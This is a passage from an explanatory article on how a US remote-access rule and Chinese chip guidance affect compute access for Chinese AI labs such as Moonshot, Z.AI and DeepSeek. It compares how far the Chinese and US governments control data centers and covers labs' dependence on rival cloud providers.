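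The American remote-access rule threatens this arrangement because data centers that already serve large Chinese customers need a licence by 17 February 2027. Moonshot has warned that losing access could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year, and Z.AI has fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The rule may not be the only cause of the delays, which Faisal also attributes to American efforts to prevent distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

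Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia spending to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting some of theirs. The companies haven't decided how much to move because they don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

They may not find enough Chinese chips to buy. The same American rule made it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories, and TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't expand quickly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China," and the company expects to spend less overall in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba may lower its 20-gigawatt target.

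The American rule could therefore bring Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers orders that Beijing's guidance had not. As long as companies could rent Nvidia's chips in Malaysia, they could follow the guidance at home and still train on the hardware they preferred.

### How different is the United States?

Companies own most of the compute in both China and the United States, and both governments act mainly by granting or refusing permission. They also use informal pressure. Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from its suppliers with a post on X, and the Chinese regulator, without publishing a rule, told companies to cancel orders for Nvidia's chips. But Anthropic could challenge Hegseth's post in court and win, while no Chinese company is publicly known to have sued over the guidance.

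The Chinese government is also more closely involved in ordinary chip purchases than the US government is. It asks Tencent how many H200s the company wants and why, while the US government doesn't normally review how many chips Amazon buys for a domestic data center. The Chinese government controls three telecom companies with substantial computing power of their own, and it can set conditions for the many data centers that receive public money.

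Even so, the Chinese government hasn't been able to direct the industry at will. It wanted companies to use Chinese chips, but they kept renting, importing and in some cases smuggling Nvidia's. In July it partly gave way by allowing some H200s into the country. It also hasn't freed the companies from ordinary financial limits. Rhodium estimates that China's AI build-out is only 15–20% as large as America's and that revenue from the companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's spending. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the report, thinks a lack of money will probably hold China back more than a lack of chips in the long run.

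The American government has much more power over data centers abroad than Beijing does. It can threaten to cut off a Malaysian data center's supply of future chips because nearly all the chips the data center wants are American designs. Beijing can block imports of those chips into China, but it has no comparable way to stop the data center from buying them or to make it rent them to Moonshot.

### Depending on a competitor's cloud

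Like Anthropic, many Chinese labs depend on companies that build rival models. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all develop their own models and have invested in several of the country's leading independent labs. Alibaba invested around $800 million in Moonshot, partly in credit for Alibaba's own cloud, and owned about 36% of the company in early 2024. This was a compute-for-equity deal like Microsoft's with OpenAI. Alibaba's Qwen models compete directly with Moonshot's Kimi.

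Some evidence suggests that Chinese cloud companies put their own models first. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent accumulated more than a million H20s in 2024 but used them mainly for internal projects instead of offering them to cloud customers, according to Omdia's findings in TechIntelPro's *China hyperscalers push AI innovation despite GPU limits*. That left fewer chips for independent labs in China to rent. It is the choice that Anthropic warned its investors about, though it doesn't mean the companies broke any promise to a customer.

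Labs such as Moonshot have also been able to use foreign data centers. If the November rule prevents this, Moonshot will probably have to rent more from Alibaba or another Chinese competitor, and those companies are short of chips themselves.

DeepSeek is less exposed because it has its own chips. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the first American export controls. But it still doesn't have enough chips. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

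The telecom companies and local governments could in principle host independent labs without favouring a model like Qwen, although China Telecom also develops models. They have spare capacity, and vouchers can make it cheaper. But if the ban on foreign chips holds, their new data centers will contain only Chinese chips, and a lab that wants to train on Nvidia chips will still have to get access to them from a competitor.
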